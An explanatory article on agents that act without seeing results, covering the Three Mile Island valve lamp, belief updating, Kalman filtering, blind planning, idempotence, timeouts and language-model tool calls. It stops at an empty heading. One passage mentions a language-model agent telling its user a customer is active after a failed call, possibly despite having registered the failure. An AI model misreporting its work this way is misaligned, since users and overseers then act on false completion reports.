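# AI agents that cannot observe the results of their instructions

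## Why sending an instruction is not the same as achieving it

In engineering and computer science, an agent is broadly anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person at a control panel, a robot or a program. Most agents issue an instruction that some other mechanism carries out, and information about the outcome comes back by a separate route, if at all. When that information is missing or wrong, the agent continues to plan around a result that may not exist. Control engineers and network designers have worked on this problem for decades. It now also affects language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, because they have begun to make payments, edit files and run commands on people's behalf.

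### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

One well-documented case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when part of a reactor core overheated. At about 4 a.m., the plant's second reactor lost its feedwater, which carries heat away through the steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the circuit. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

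The control panel had a lamp for this valve. The lamp was lit while current flowed to the solenoid, an electromagnet that opened the valve, and went out when the current stopped. A dark lamp meant that the command to open had ended and the valve should be closing. It did not show the valve's actual position, but the operators read it as "closed". According to a later background account by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the instruments indicated a closed valve and the staff did not realise that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

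Eight days after the accident the regulator issued a preliminary chronology with NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Its times are approximate.

| Time after the loss of feedwater | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 12–15 seconds | Pressure falls to the point where the valve should close |
| 30 seconds | All three auxiliary feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves downstream block the flow |
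| 1 minute | The pressurizer's level indication begins to rise |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection of cooling water starts |
| 4½ and 10½ minutes | One injection pump goes off by hand, then a second goes off |
| 8 minutes | Auxiliary feedwater flows after the closed valves open |
| 15 minutes | A safety disk bursts on the tank that catches the relief valve's discharge |
| 1¼ hours and 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators switch off the main coolant pumps, two at a time |
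| 1¾–2 hours | The core begins to heat up |
| 2.3 hours | An operator isolates the relief valve |

So the valve leaked for more than two and a quarter hours after the command to close it.

The lamp was not the only cause. The bulletin lists six human, design and mechanical failures, and it ties the early shutdown of emergency cooling most directly to a different instrument, the pressurizer level indicator. Steam had formed elsewhere in the circuit, and the level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water, so operators apparently inferred that the system was too full. The lamp most likely kept them from considering the correct explanation, because a crew that believes the relief valve is shut has little reason to read a rising level as the sign of a leak. Some evidence did suggest that the valve was open, notably the disk that burst at 15 minutes. The bulletin attributes the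 burst to the valve's continued discharge, but it was written after the cause was known.

Investigators disagreed from the start about how far to blame the operators. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, a study for the NRC, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale photographic mock-up of the control panels and had the crew on duty that morning walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. They attributed the errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, not to any deficiency in the operators. The control room's vertical panels held 1,900 displays, and a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of them. Written instructions for control actions seldom described the response that a correct action should produce, so operators had nothing to compare the plant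 against. The President's Commission on the accident, which Malone and colleagues quote in support of their view, placed more blame on the crew. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor, but judged that an accident of this kind was eventually inevitable given the other deficiencies. On either account, better reasoning alone would not have been enough, because the panel did not show the fact that would have corrected the crew.

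### Two channels, and what an agent believes about them

The *effect channel* is the path by which an instruction changes the world. In the accident, the relief valve's effect channel ran from the controller through the solenoid to the valve and the escaping steam. The *response channel* is the path by which the agent learns whether the change happened. For this valve, it was a lamp and whoever looked at it. The lamp took its signal from the solenoid, upstream of the part that stuck, so no fault beyond the solenoid could alter the lamp.

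Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, apply the same pair of terms to software agents and give them a compact notation. An agent dispatches an action *a* and receives a response *r*. The true state of the world is *S* before the dispatch and *S′* after it. They call a tool *atomic* if and only if

*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

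meaning that the response faithfully encodes the change, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. At Three Mile Island, *a* was the command to close, *r* was a dark lamp, and *S* and *S′* both had the valve open. The response was exactly what a successful closing would have produced.

Achievement then needs a definition that doesn't mention *r*. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use a *postcondition*, a testable statement of what must be true of the world if the action worked. They write it as a function *C*(*S′*), which equals 1 if the state after the action shows all the expected effects, fully and correctly, and 0 otherwise. In one of their test tasks, an agent has to record an invoice. The postcondition requires that the row exists in the table with the right invoice number and a matching amount, so a row with the wrong amount fails even if the reply reports success.

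The definition of an atomic tool is stricter than most agents need. A reply that established whether *C*(*S′*) is 1 would be enough, even if it omitted everything else about the change. The notation also assumes a single state after the instruction, but a real instruction may take effect in a second, in an hour, or in stages. An agent that checks too early can get a true answer about a state that is still changing into the right one.

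An agent works in a *closed loop* when it observes the results of its actions and uses them to choose the next one, and in an *open loop* when it acts without observing them. The distinction applies to each quantity separately. The operators had nearly two thousand displays, and their loop was closed for many quantities. It was open for the position of the relief valve, because the lamp they relied on would have gone dark whether the valve shut or stuck open.

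In the meantime, the agent has a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. An operator might assign 99% to "the valve is shut" and 1% to "the valve has stuck", and each new observation should change those probabilities by a definite amount. Few people or programs track these probabilities explicitly. Even so, the idea of a belief state accounts for the probability that the agent should still give to the instruction having failed, which a simple note of "done" leaves out.

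A *stale belief* is one that the agent still acts on although it is no longer true, or never was. If a valve closed and later worked loose, the belief that it was shut would no longer be true. At Three Mile Island, the crew's belief that the valve had shut was false from the start, because the valve had stuck open, and it leaked until someone cut off the leak by other means.

An agent can be wrong about the effect of a particular action in two ways. A *false success* is believing or reporting that an action had its effect when it did not, as with the relief valve. This leaves work undone, and later steps can then build on it. A *false failure* is believing that an action had no effect when it did, which tends to produce duplicates. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give the example of a payment that goes through while the response gets lost; the agent sees an error and tries again, and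 the customer pays twice. An agent that guards against one of these errors by always assuming success or always assuming failure becomes prone to the other.

### Four ways to lack feedback

A response channel can let an agent down in four ways, and each has an everyday counterpart in software.

- No reply comes at all. An agent asks a payment service to charge a card, and the connection drops before any answer returns.
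- The reply comes late. An agent starts an overnight data import and publishes a report from the data before the message that the import failed arrives.
- The reply concerns the wrong thing. An agent sends an email, and the mail server answers that it has accepted the message, which leaves open whether anyone will receive it.
- The reply is false. An agent saves a file to a full disk, and the saving program returns "saved" without having checked.

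An agent can tell that it has received no response, but not why, because either the request or the response may have been lost. If it assumes that the instruction had no effect, it does so without evidence. A late response causes a different problem, because the agent may already have taken several steps that depend on the instruction having succeeded. Delays can also mislead an agent that checks the result itself. Many large databases keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so an agent that writes a record and immediately reads it back may reach a copy that has not yet changed and wrongly conclude that the write failed.

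An *acknowledgement* is a reply stating that an instruction has reached some stage, such as received, started or finished. Because the reply is accurate, an agent can easily mistake it for evidence that the instruction has reached a later stage. Two such acknowledgements occurred within half a minute at Three Mile Island. The valve lamp correctly showed that the command to open had ended, but not whether the valve had closed. The auxiliary feedwater pumps were correctly shown as running, but this did not tell the crew whether water was flowing, and none reached the steam generators until the discharge valves opened about eight minutes into the accident.

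A false reply is one whose sender misreports what happened, because of a bug, a careless default or, at worst, someone's intent. The line between this kind and the previous one is not sharp. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe compound actions that the server only partly completes while returning HTTP 200, the web's standard code for a successful request. That reply is true but beside the point if the code is taken to mean "your request was processed", and false if it is taken to mean "your update was made". Either way, the agent receives a report of success for an action that failed. Such a failure is *unsignalled*, while a *signalled* failure comes back as an error, which the agent can react to.

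The same paper lists four failure modes by technical cause: a timeout after dispatch, delayed visibility, partial success, and a "stale conflict". The first three match the ways of lacking feedback described above. In a stale conflict, the agent reads the state of the world, another process changes it, and the agent's instruction then fails because it relied on the old reading. The reply may be prompt and accurate, but the agent's false belief dates from before the action. The paper also stresses that an agent's belief can be false even when the agent and the tool are each working correctly. This can happen if the network drops as few as one message in ten thousand.

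### What a language-model agent perceives

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or open a valve by itself. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to an ordinary program that can, and the two take turns.

InfoQ (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The surrounding program sends the model the user's message along with other context. The model's output may contain a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The program runs the tool, then sends the original text back to the model with the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output added. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message for the user.

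*Tool use with Claude*, an Anthropic guide for developers building on Claude, describes the same exchange, in which the model requests a tool, the developer's code runs the operation, and the code sends back a result. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, which changes who executes the call but doesn't let the model observe anything more. According to the documentation, when developers write their own tools, Claude never receives the tool's code, only the developer's description of the tool and the result that the code returned.

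Such an agent learns about the result of an instruction through text, or an image when a tool returns a screenshot, and a programmer decided what the tool should return. An email tool might return "sent" as soon as it has handed the message to a queue. Like the valve lamp, it then confirms only that the instruction was sent, and the model can't see what happened to the message in the queue. A tool that returns an empty string both on success and on certain failures is worse. A person in the control room could in principle have walked over to the pipe or noticed the heat, but a language-model agent can check only through the tools it has. An agent with a tool for reading the database can look at the record it meant to change, though it may not do so.

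The same record also contains what the agent wrote. In the other task that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested, the agent must create a customer record, set the status to active, and send exactly one welcome message. Suppose the call to set the status times out. If the model then writes "The customer is active; next I will send the welcome message", that sentence is added to the agent's record with the timeout error, and the model reads both on the next round. Labels distinguish what the model wrote from what a tool returned, but the model receives both as text to continue from. A few rounds later, the record contains one old error and perhaps several confident statements that assume the status was set.

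The record's length is also limited. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the text grows with the conversation, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could fill the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can handle at once. Some of the text must then be left out, which may include the original error message.

Here, an agent "believes" something if it takes it for granted in its later actions and reports. This definition does not depend on any view about the inner life of language models. An agent that sends the welcome message takes the activation for granted in its actions, whether or not it ever wrote a sentence about it, and an agent that tells its user "the customer is now active" takes it for granted in its report. Usually the two agree, but an agent can announce success and then query the record again, in which case it has reported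 the activation as fact without relying on it in its actions. The same approach works for people. When operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water, that action was evidence of how full they thought the system was.

A drawback of this usage is that it covers both an agent that has mistaken a failed action for a finished one and an agent that reports completion although its other behaviour suggests it has registered the failure. Telling them apart takes evidence beyond the report, such as what the tools returned and what the agent did next. In both cases, the user who reads "the customer is now active" closes the ticket while the customer is still inactive.

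## What an agent can know and plan without observing results

An agent that cannot observe the result of an instruction may still know how often such instructions work, and from that it can calculate how confident to be that this one worked. Sometimes it can also choose a sequence of instructions that ends in the right state whatever the unobserved results are.

### Belief with and without an observation

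Let *b*(*s*) be the probability that the agent assigns to state *s* before it acts. To update this belief it needs two models. The transition model *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*. The observation model *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) gives the probability of receiving observation *o* if the world has ended up in *s′*. The agent begins with a prediction, adding up all the ways of arriving in each state:

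*b̄*(*s′*) = Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

When an observation arrives, the agent multiplies each predicted probability by the likelihood of that observation and then normalises, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) *b̄*(*s′*) / *N*, where *N* is the sum of the same product over all states.

Without an observation the agent can only predict, and its new belief is simply

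*b′*(*s′*) = Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

Suppose an operator at Three Mile Island assigns a probability of 99% to the valve being shut and 1% to it being stuck open. The lamp goes dark in both cases, so updating on it multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and normalising returns them to 99% and 1%. Looking at the lamp therefore gives the operator no information about the valve's position. The safety disk that burst at 15 minutes does give information, because a burst is more likely if the valve is stuck. As an illustration with invented figures, let the probability of a burst by then be 0.5 if the valve is stuck and 0.005 if it is shut. The products are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495, and normalising them raises the chance that the valve is stuck from 1% to about 50%.

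If the operator had started by giving "stuck" a probability of zero, the product would also have been zero, however strong the evidence. An agent that records an instruction as simply "done" has the same problem. It treats the result as certain, so under this rule no evidence can correct it if it is wrong.

Treating "probably done" as "done" also becomes a larger error with each step. If an agent sets up a new account with ten instructions, each of which succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all ten have worked is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An agent that marks each instruction as done when it sends it treats this probability as 1. By the fourteenth instruction, at least one has more likely than not failed.

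The chance that all ten instructions work also depends on whether their failures are independent. If each instruction has a 0.95 chance of working, but all ten depend on one server and fail together or not at all, the chance that all ten work is also 0.95. If no two failures ever coincide, it drops to 0.50, the lowest value possible. The success rate per instruction matters more. With independent failures, the chance that all ten work is 0.90 when the rate is 0.99, and only 0.35 when the rate is 0.90. An agent that never observes results can't find out which rate applies to it, so it has to get the figure from someone who has checked.

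### What silence is worth

People often say that no news is good news, and the update rule shows how good. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction works and *d* the share of failures that would have produced a report by now. Assume also that successes produce no message. Then hearing nothing leaves the agent with

P(success | silence) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.6, this comes to 0.95 / 0.97, or about 0.979. If failures are never reported, *d* is zero and the result stays at 0.95 however long the agent waits.

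| Share of failures that would be reported | One instruction, no news | Ten independent instructions, no news about any |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.964 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.979 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The middle row, probably the most instructive, shows a system that reports most of its failures. Such a system is fairly safe for one instruction, but if it reports no failures over ten, there is still nearly a one in five chance that at least one instruction failed.

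The value of *d* depends on how long the agent has waited. If a system eventually reports 60% of failures, but only half of those reports arrive within the first hour, *d* is 0.3 after an hour, and an agent that has received no failure report by then can assign a probability of 0.964 to success. An agent that assumes success after one minute without a report is using a report rate that applies only much later. The value of *d* also depends on whether the failure disables the reporting. A power cut that stops a pump may also disable its alarm, and failures that do so contribute nothing to *d*, even if the alarm has worked in every test.

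When successes are normally confirmed, silence is evidence of failure instead. Suppose that 98% of successes produce a confirmation and failures produce nothing. Silence then has a probability of 0.02 after a success and 1 after a failure, so the same initial 0.95 probability of success falls to 0.019 / 0.069, or about 0.28. An agent therefore has to know which events normally produce a message before it can draw any conclusion from an empty inbox. Deciding what to do when an expected confirmation doesn't arrive is the problem of retries.

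### How fast uncertainty grows

Many of the things agents act on are quantities, such as a vehicle's position or the temperature of a room. For these it is convenient to describe the belief by a best estimate and a variance *P*, the average squared error of that estimate. Suppose that from one step to the next any deviation gets multiplied by a number *a*, and that random disturbances add a variance of *q*. Without measurements, the variance then follows

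*P′* = *a*²*P* + *q*.

The number *a* depends on the system, not on the agent. In a room that drifts back towards the temperature outdoors, deviations shrink, so *a* is below 1. For a broom balanced on a fingertip, a small lean grows, so *a* is above 1. The results below are for ten steps without a measurement, starting from *P* = 1 with *q* = 1.

| *a* | Variance after ten steps | Typical error (its square root) | If the agent never measures |
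|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | Settles at about 2.8 |
| 1 | 11 | 3.3 | Grows by 1 per step |
| 1.2 | 123 | 11.1 | Grows by more than 44% per step |

So an agent can run a self-correcting system open loop indefinitely if a typical error of 1.7 is acceptable. With *a* = 1.2, it needs occasional observations. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives how often. The paper uses the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, and assumes that each measurement arrives independently with probability *λ*. When a measurement is missing, the equations reduce exactly to carrying the last prediction forward, which is equivalent to the predict-only rule above.

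They found a critical arrival rate. Above it, the expected variance stays bounded. At or below it, the expected variance can grow without limit. For a single quantity the critical rate is

*λ*c = 1 − 1/*a*².

The reason is that the variance grows during gaps between measurements. A gap of *k* steps has probability (1 − *λ*)*ᵏ* and increases the variance by a factor of *a*²*ᵏ*. Long gaps are rare but increase the variance more, so the average stays finite only if (1 − *λ*)*a*² is less than 1. For *a* = 1.2, *λ* must exceed 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31, so measurements at slightly less than one step in three are enough to keep the average error finite.

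An arrival rate just above the critical rate is too low a design target, because the error variance is finite there but can still be very large. Sinopoli and colleagues also give a lower bound on the long-run average variance, which for one quantity is *q* / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*a*²). With *a* = 1.2 and *q* = 1, the bound is 3.6 when half the measurements arrive, 7.4 when 40% arrive, and 156 when 31% arrive. In a simulation of a system whose deviations grow by a factor of 1.25 per step, the critical rate is 0.36. The estimate was practically useless for control at an arrival rate of 0.3, and raising the rate to 0.4 cut the error by roughly three orders of magnitude.

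For systems with several linked quantities, the critical rate is at least 1 − 1/*a*², where *a* is now the growth factor of the fastest-growing component, but it can be higher. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, traced the difference to a kind of cycle among the system's components. They proved that taking measurements at slightly random times, instead of at fixed intervals, breaks these cycles and almost surely lowers the critical rate to the value given by the simple formula.

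The other limit is more worrying in practice, because losses on real networks tend to come in bursts. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in a paper also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analysed losses that follow a Markov process, in which the chance of losing the next measurement depends on whether the last one got through. If one loss follows another with probability 0.8, an outage continues for a further *k* steps with probability 0.8*ᵏ*. With *a* = 1.2, the product in the argument about gaps is 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15, which is above 1, so the expected error grows without limit even if the channel delivers 90% of measurements overall. The agent therefore can't judge from the delivery rate alone whether its error will stay bounded, and the length of the outages can matter more.

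### Commands sent with and without acknowledgement

So far the agent has known what it did to the system. If its commands can get lost, it may not know even that. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) studies a controller that sends commands to an actuator, the device that carries them out, and receives measurements back, both over unreliable networks. If a command gets lost, the actuator does nothing in that step. The paper compares "TCP-like" networks, where the sender learns whether each command arrived, with "UDP-like" networks, where it never does. The names come from two common internet protocols, of which only TCP acknowledges what it receives.

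Consider a command of size *u*, measured by how far it should shift the quantity, which arrives with probability *ν*. With an acknowledgement, the controller knows whether the shift was *u* or zero. The variance follows *P′* = *a*²*P* + *q* as before, and the command does not appear in it. Without an acknowledgement, the best prediction is a shift of *νu*, which is never what happens, and the variance becomes

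*P′* = *a*²*P* + *q* + *ν*(1 − *ν*)*u*².

If 90% of commands arrive and the controller sends a command of size 10, it should predict a shift of 9 and add 9 to its variance. A command of size 1 adds only 0.09, so the controller's uncertainty about the world now depends on the size of its commands. With *a* = 1, ten separate commands of size 1 add 0.9 in total, a tenth of what the single large command adds, as long as their losses are independent.

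This breaks the *separation principle*, on which control engineers rely. The principle lets them design the estimator, which works out the state of the system, without considering the controller, which chooses the commands. Schenato and colleagues show that the principle holds when commands are acknowledged. The best command is then a multiple of the estimated state, and the designer can calculate the multiplier in advance. Without acknowledgements, the principle fails. A large command may correct a large error, but it also leaves the controller less sure of the system's state when it chooses the next command, so the best choice has to weigh both effects.

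The proof uses a deliberately simple example in which the controller tries to hold a single quantity near zero, with no natural drift and no random disturbance. On the last step, the best command is the estimate with its sign reversed. One step earlier, the cost includes a fraction with *ν*(1 − *ν*)*u*² in its denominator, because the uncertainty the command creates changes how useful the next measurement is. The best command is therefore generally no longer a fixed multiple of the estimate. Perfect measurements of the whole state make it a fixed multiple again, but they don't restore the separation, because the command still affects the uncertainty.

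Losing acknowledgements also makes the system harder to keep stable. With acknowledgements, commands and measurements each have their own critical arrival rate. For a single quantity with *a* = 1.1, both rates are about 0.17, and more measurements can't make up for too few commands. Without acknowledgements, the rate needed on one path depends on the rate on the other, and some combinations of rates that would otherwise work no longer do. One example is a two-link robot arm that a motor at its base must balance upright, with a new command every five milliseconds. Putting the reported growth rates into the formula gives a critical delivery rate of about 17% for acknowledged commands. That is low for an arm that would otherwise fall over, and it comes from a model of the arm that holds only near the upright position.

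The acknowledgement in this model confirms that the command reached the actuator, and it arrives within the same time step. In this model, actuators always obey the commands they receive. The result therefore measures the benefit of knowing about delivery when everything after delivery works. Where valves can stick, as one did at Three Mile Island, the controller's model would have to include sticking as a separate kind of failure.

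### Instructions that work from any starting point

With the right instructions, an agent can also remove uncertainty without observing anything. *Conformant planning* is the search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state the world might be in, without any observations. If each action has a definite result in each state, the agent doesn't need probabilities. It can keep a list of the states that remain possible and look for actions that shorten it.

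For example, a machine might have four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and two buttons. Button *a* moves it forward one position, or from 3 back to 0. Button *b* moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in any other position. An agent that can't see the machine and doesn't know its starting position presses *b*, then *a* three times, then *b*, then *a* three times, then *b*.

| Buttons pressed | Possible positions afterwards |
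|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| *b* | 0, 1, 2 |
| *aaa* | 3, 0, 1 |
| *b* | 0, 1 |
| *aaa* | 3, 0 |
| *b* | 0 |

After nine presses, the agent knows that the machine is in position 0. Computer scientists call such a sequence a *reset word*. Only button *b* reduces the number of possible positions, because it sends two different positions to the same place. Button *a* shifts the possibilities round without merging any, so an agent with only that button would remain as uncertain as it was at the start.

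Instead of a full reset, the agent can aim only to rule out one position. A single press of *b* guarantees that the machine is not in position 3, which might be enough if position 3 is the dangerous one. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026), a survey of open problems in this field, calls such a sequence an avoiding word. In the four-position machine, the agent can rule out any given position in at most four presses, while a full reset takes nine.

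It is easy to check whether a machine has a reset word. It has one exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence takes both to the same state, and the best known method for testing all the pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of states. It is harder to determine how long the word must be. The machine above belongs to a family with *n* states whose shortest reset word has (*n* − 1)² letters, hence the nine presses. According to the Černý conjecture, which dates from the 1960s and remains unproved, no *n*-state machine with a reset word needs more. The best upper bound that Szykuła reports is about 0.1654*n*³. For a hundred states, the conjectured maximum is therefore 9,801 steps, while the proven bound is roughly 165,000. Typical machines seem to have far shorter reset words. For a random machine with two buttons, the length of the shortest reset word almost certainly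 grows no faster than √*n* log *n*.

Engineers arrived at the same idea through factory assembly, where parts come out of a box facing different directions and must be turned the same way. *Between primitive and 2-transitive* (2015), a mathematical survey, gives the example of a part on a conveyor that may lie in any of four orientations. A fixed sequence of operations leaves it facing the right way, whichever way it arrived.

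*An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) tested this with a real robot. A flat object was dropped into a tray in a random orientation, and an industrial arm tilted the tray. As the object slid into walls, along them and into corners, some tilts reduced the number of orientations it could be in. For some objects, a planning program could find a series of tilts that left only one. The wall works like button *b*, because objects that arrive at different angles leave at the same angle. Erdmann and Mason describe this as a mechanical decision that replaces a sensor query. The program used a simple model of how objects slide, and they wrote of its plans that "sometimes the programs work".

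*Tilt Automata* (Fekete, Friemel and colleagues, 2026) builds on the tray idea, but with particles too small to carry sensors or motors. It considers drug-carrying particles scattered through a maze of channels, where an outside force such as a magnetic field pushes them all the same way at once. In the main model, each particle slides until it hits a wall. Gathering every particle in one place is the same problem as bringing a single particle to a known place when it could have started anywhere. The paper is theoretical, but it shows when acting blind can't work. In some mazes, the particles end up trapped in separate parts. In others, all the particles can reach the same spots, but no sequence of pushes brings them together.

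### Absolute and relative commands

Ordinary instructions differ in the same way. "Set the heating to 20 degrees" is an absolute command. It works like a reset word of length one, because the thermostat ends at 20 whatever its previous setting. "Raise the heating by 2 degrees" is a relative command. Like button *a*, it shifts every possible setting by the same amount, so the agent is as unsure of the setting as before.

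Suppose the thermostat is at 18, the agent wants 20, and each command independently has a 95% chance of arriving. The agent receives no reply, so it sends the command twice in case one doesn't arrive.

| What arrives | Probability | "Set to 20", sent twice | "Raise by 2", sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both commands | 90.25% | 20 | 22 |
| One command | 9.5% | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 0.25% | 18 | 18 |

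Repeating the absolute command raises the chance of the right setting from 95% to 99.75%, while repeating the relative one lowers it from 95% to 9.5%. This is because the absolute command is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Button *b* is idempotent too, although one press doesn't determine the position. So is every push in the sliding model of Fekete and colleagues, since a particle already against the left wall stays there when pushed left again. Idempotence makes duplicates harmless, but to remove the agent's ignorance as well, a command has to take different states to the same state.

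Absolute commands also have drawbacks. They overwrite whatever anyone else has done. If a colleague has turned the heating down to 16 because a window is broken, "set to 20" undoes that decision, whereas "raise by 2" would have kept part of it. A delayed "set to 20" that arrives after a later "set to 15" leaves the wrong value in place. The agent must also know the right final value. A warehouse agent that has received two more boxes can say "add 2" without knowing how many are on the shelf, but to say "set the stock to 42" it needs a correct count, which it may not have. The absolute form is nearly always better for a setting that one agent controls, but neither form is safe for a total that several people contribute to when the agent cannot observe the result.

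### The limits of planning without feedback

Finding a blind plan can be extremely hard. The quick test for a reset word needs a full list of the machine's states, and most real problems don't come with one. Thirty on/off switches can be described in one line but have about a billion possible combinations, and an agent that doesn't know the switches' positions has to reason about sets of those combinations. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete for problems described this compactly. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the description.

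Planning is even harder when probabilities are involved. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is undecidable whether some sequence of instructions, of any length, reaches the goal with a probability above, say, 90%. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has.

Partial knowledge of the starting point can also make planning harder than having none. When the particles fill every square of the maze, Fekete and colleagues can find a gathering sequence, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time. When particles occupy only some squares, deciding whether they can be gathered is in general PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which no efficient method is known. A sequence that works from every square also works from any smaller set of squares. The hard cases are those where no sequence works from every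 square, so the agent has to look for one that relies on what it knows about the starting point.

These are worst cases, and agents rarely need plans of unlimited length. In the maze, repeating a push or immediately following it with the opposite push gains nothing, so a useful sequence alternates between horizontal and vertical pushes. That leaves only 2,048 sequences of ten pushes to try. For short plans, the accuracy of the agent's model may matter more than the difficulty of the search.

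The four-position machine shows how much a blind plan depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. If every press registers, the nine presses always leave the machine in position 0. If each press instead has a 5% chance of doing nothing, and the machine is equally likely to start in any position, the probability that it ends in position 0 is about 78%. That is higher than the 25% probability at the start, but an agent that trusts the original model would still be certain that the machine is in position 0.

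Repeating the sequence does not help either. In the perfect model, a second run does no harm, because the machine ends in position 0 again. With unreliable buttons, a second run lowers the probability of ending there to about 73%. Each run contains six presses of *a*, a relative command, and each press is another chance to throw off the count. If the machine had a "go to 0" button with the same 5% failure rate, two presses would have raised the probability above 99.8%.

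An agent that knew about the 5% could have calculated all this in advance and might have chosen a different plan. But an agent could not have learned that figure by pressing the buttons, because a run in which every button worked looks the same to it as a run in which two failed.

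## Missing replies and when to try again

An agent that charges a card or sends an email normally gets a reply within seconds. If none arrives, the program making the call stops waiting after a set time and returns a *timeout*, an error that means only that no reply came in time. The agent doesn't know whether the instruction worked, but must decide whether to send it again.

### What a timeout shows

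Suppose a payment service carries out every request that reaches it and replies to each one. The network loses 2% of requests on the way there and 3% of replies on the way back, independently. Of 10,000 charges, 200 never reach the service. The other 9,800 go through, but the replies to 294 of them get lost. The agent therefore sees 494 timeouts, and in 294 of those cases the customer has already paid:

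P(done | no reply) = (0.98 × 0.03) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.60.

The timeout lowers the probability that the charge went through from 98% to 60%. A *blind retry*, sent without checking whether the first charge succeeded, reaches the service 98% of the time, so it charges the customer twice in about 58% of cases.

If the two loss rates were swapped, the probability that a timed-out request had arrived would fall from 0.60 to 0.39. Timeouts would be just as frequent, because the chance that a request and its reply both get through is 0.98 × 0.97 either way, so the agent can't infer from its own timeouts which figure applies.

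The calculation also assumes that each request has either arrived or been lost by the time the agent gives up. But a request may still be waiting in a queue, with no outcome yet. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle payments, includes a query that reads the authoritative log directly and correctly returns "unknown" until the outcome exists. Repeating the query does not produce an outcome sooner.

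### The Two Generals problem

Sending more messages doesn't solve the problem, because the service would confirm the charge, the agent would confirm the confirmation, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows why by analysing a problem from Gray (1978). Two divisions of an army camp on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they win, and if only one attacks it loses, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Their only link is a messenger who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured.

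General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A couldn't tell whether that message arrived.

The proof works by removing the last message. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack too, even if that message is lost. So the exchange works without it, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. That leaves only an exchange with no messages, in which B never hears of the plan. The result holds even though the messenger in the story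 gets through every time, because the generals still have to allow for the possibility that he didn't.

Halpern and Moses explain the result by looking at what each general knows about the other's knowledge. After the first message arrives, B knows of the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows. Each delivered message adds at most one more level. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct protocol, an attack must be common knowledge at the moment it happens. They also prove that if messages can get lost arbitrarily, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. (Generals who share a clock, for example, have common knowledge of the time without any messages.) So under any protocol that never lets one general attack alone, neither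 general ever attacks.

These proofs concern guarantees, but the generals could accept a small risk instead. A could send three messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger fails 2% of the time, A attacks alone with probability 0.02³, or eight in a million. More messengers would lower this risk but never eliminate it. The calculation holds only if the messengers fail independently, and a patrol on the only path could capture all three.

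Most instructions also require less than a joint attack does. An agent charging a card needs to know that the charge happened, and a single reply confirms that. The service doesn't need to know that the agent knows, and the two don't need to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many real systems can attain. These are enough when actions only need to happen eventually or within a fixed time of each other. The agent can also repeat the instruction until a reply arrives, if repeating it does no harm.

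### Keys that make repetition harmless

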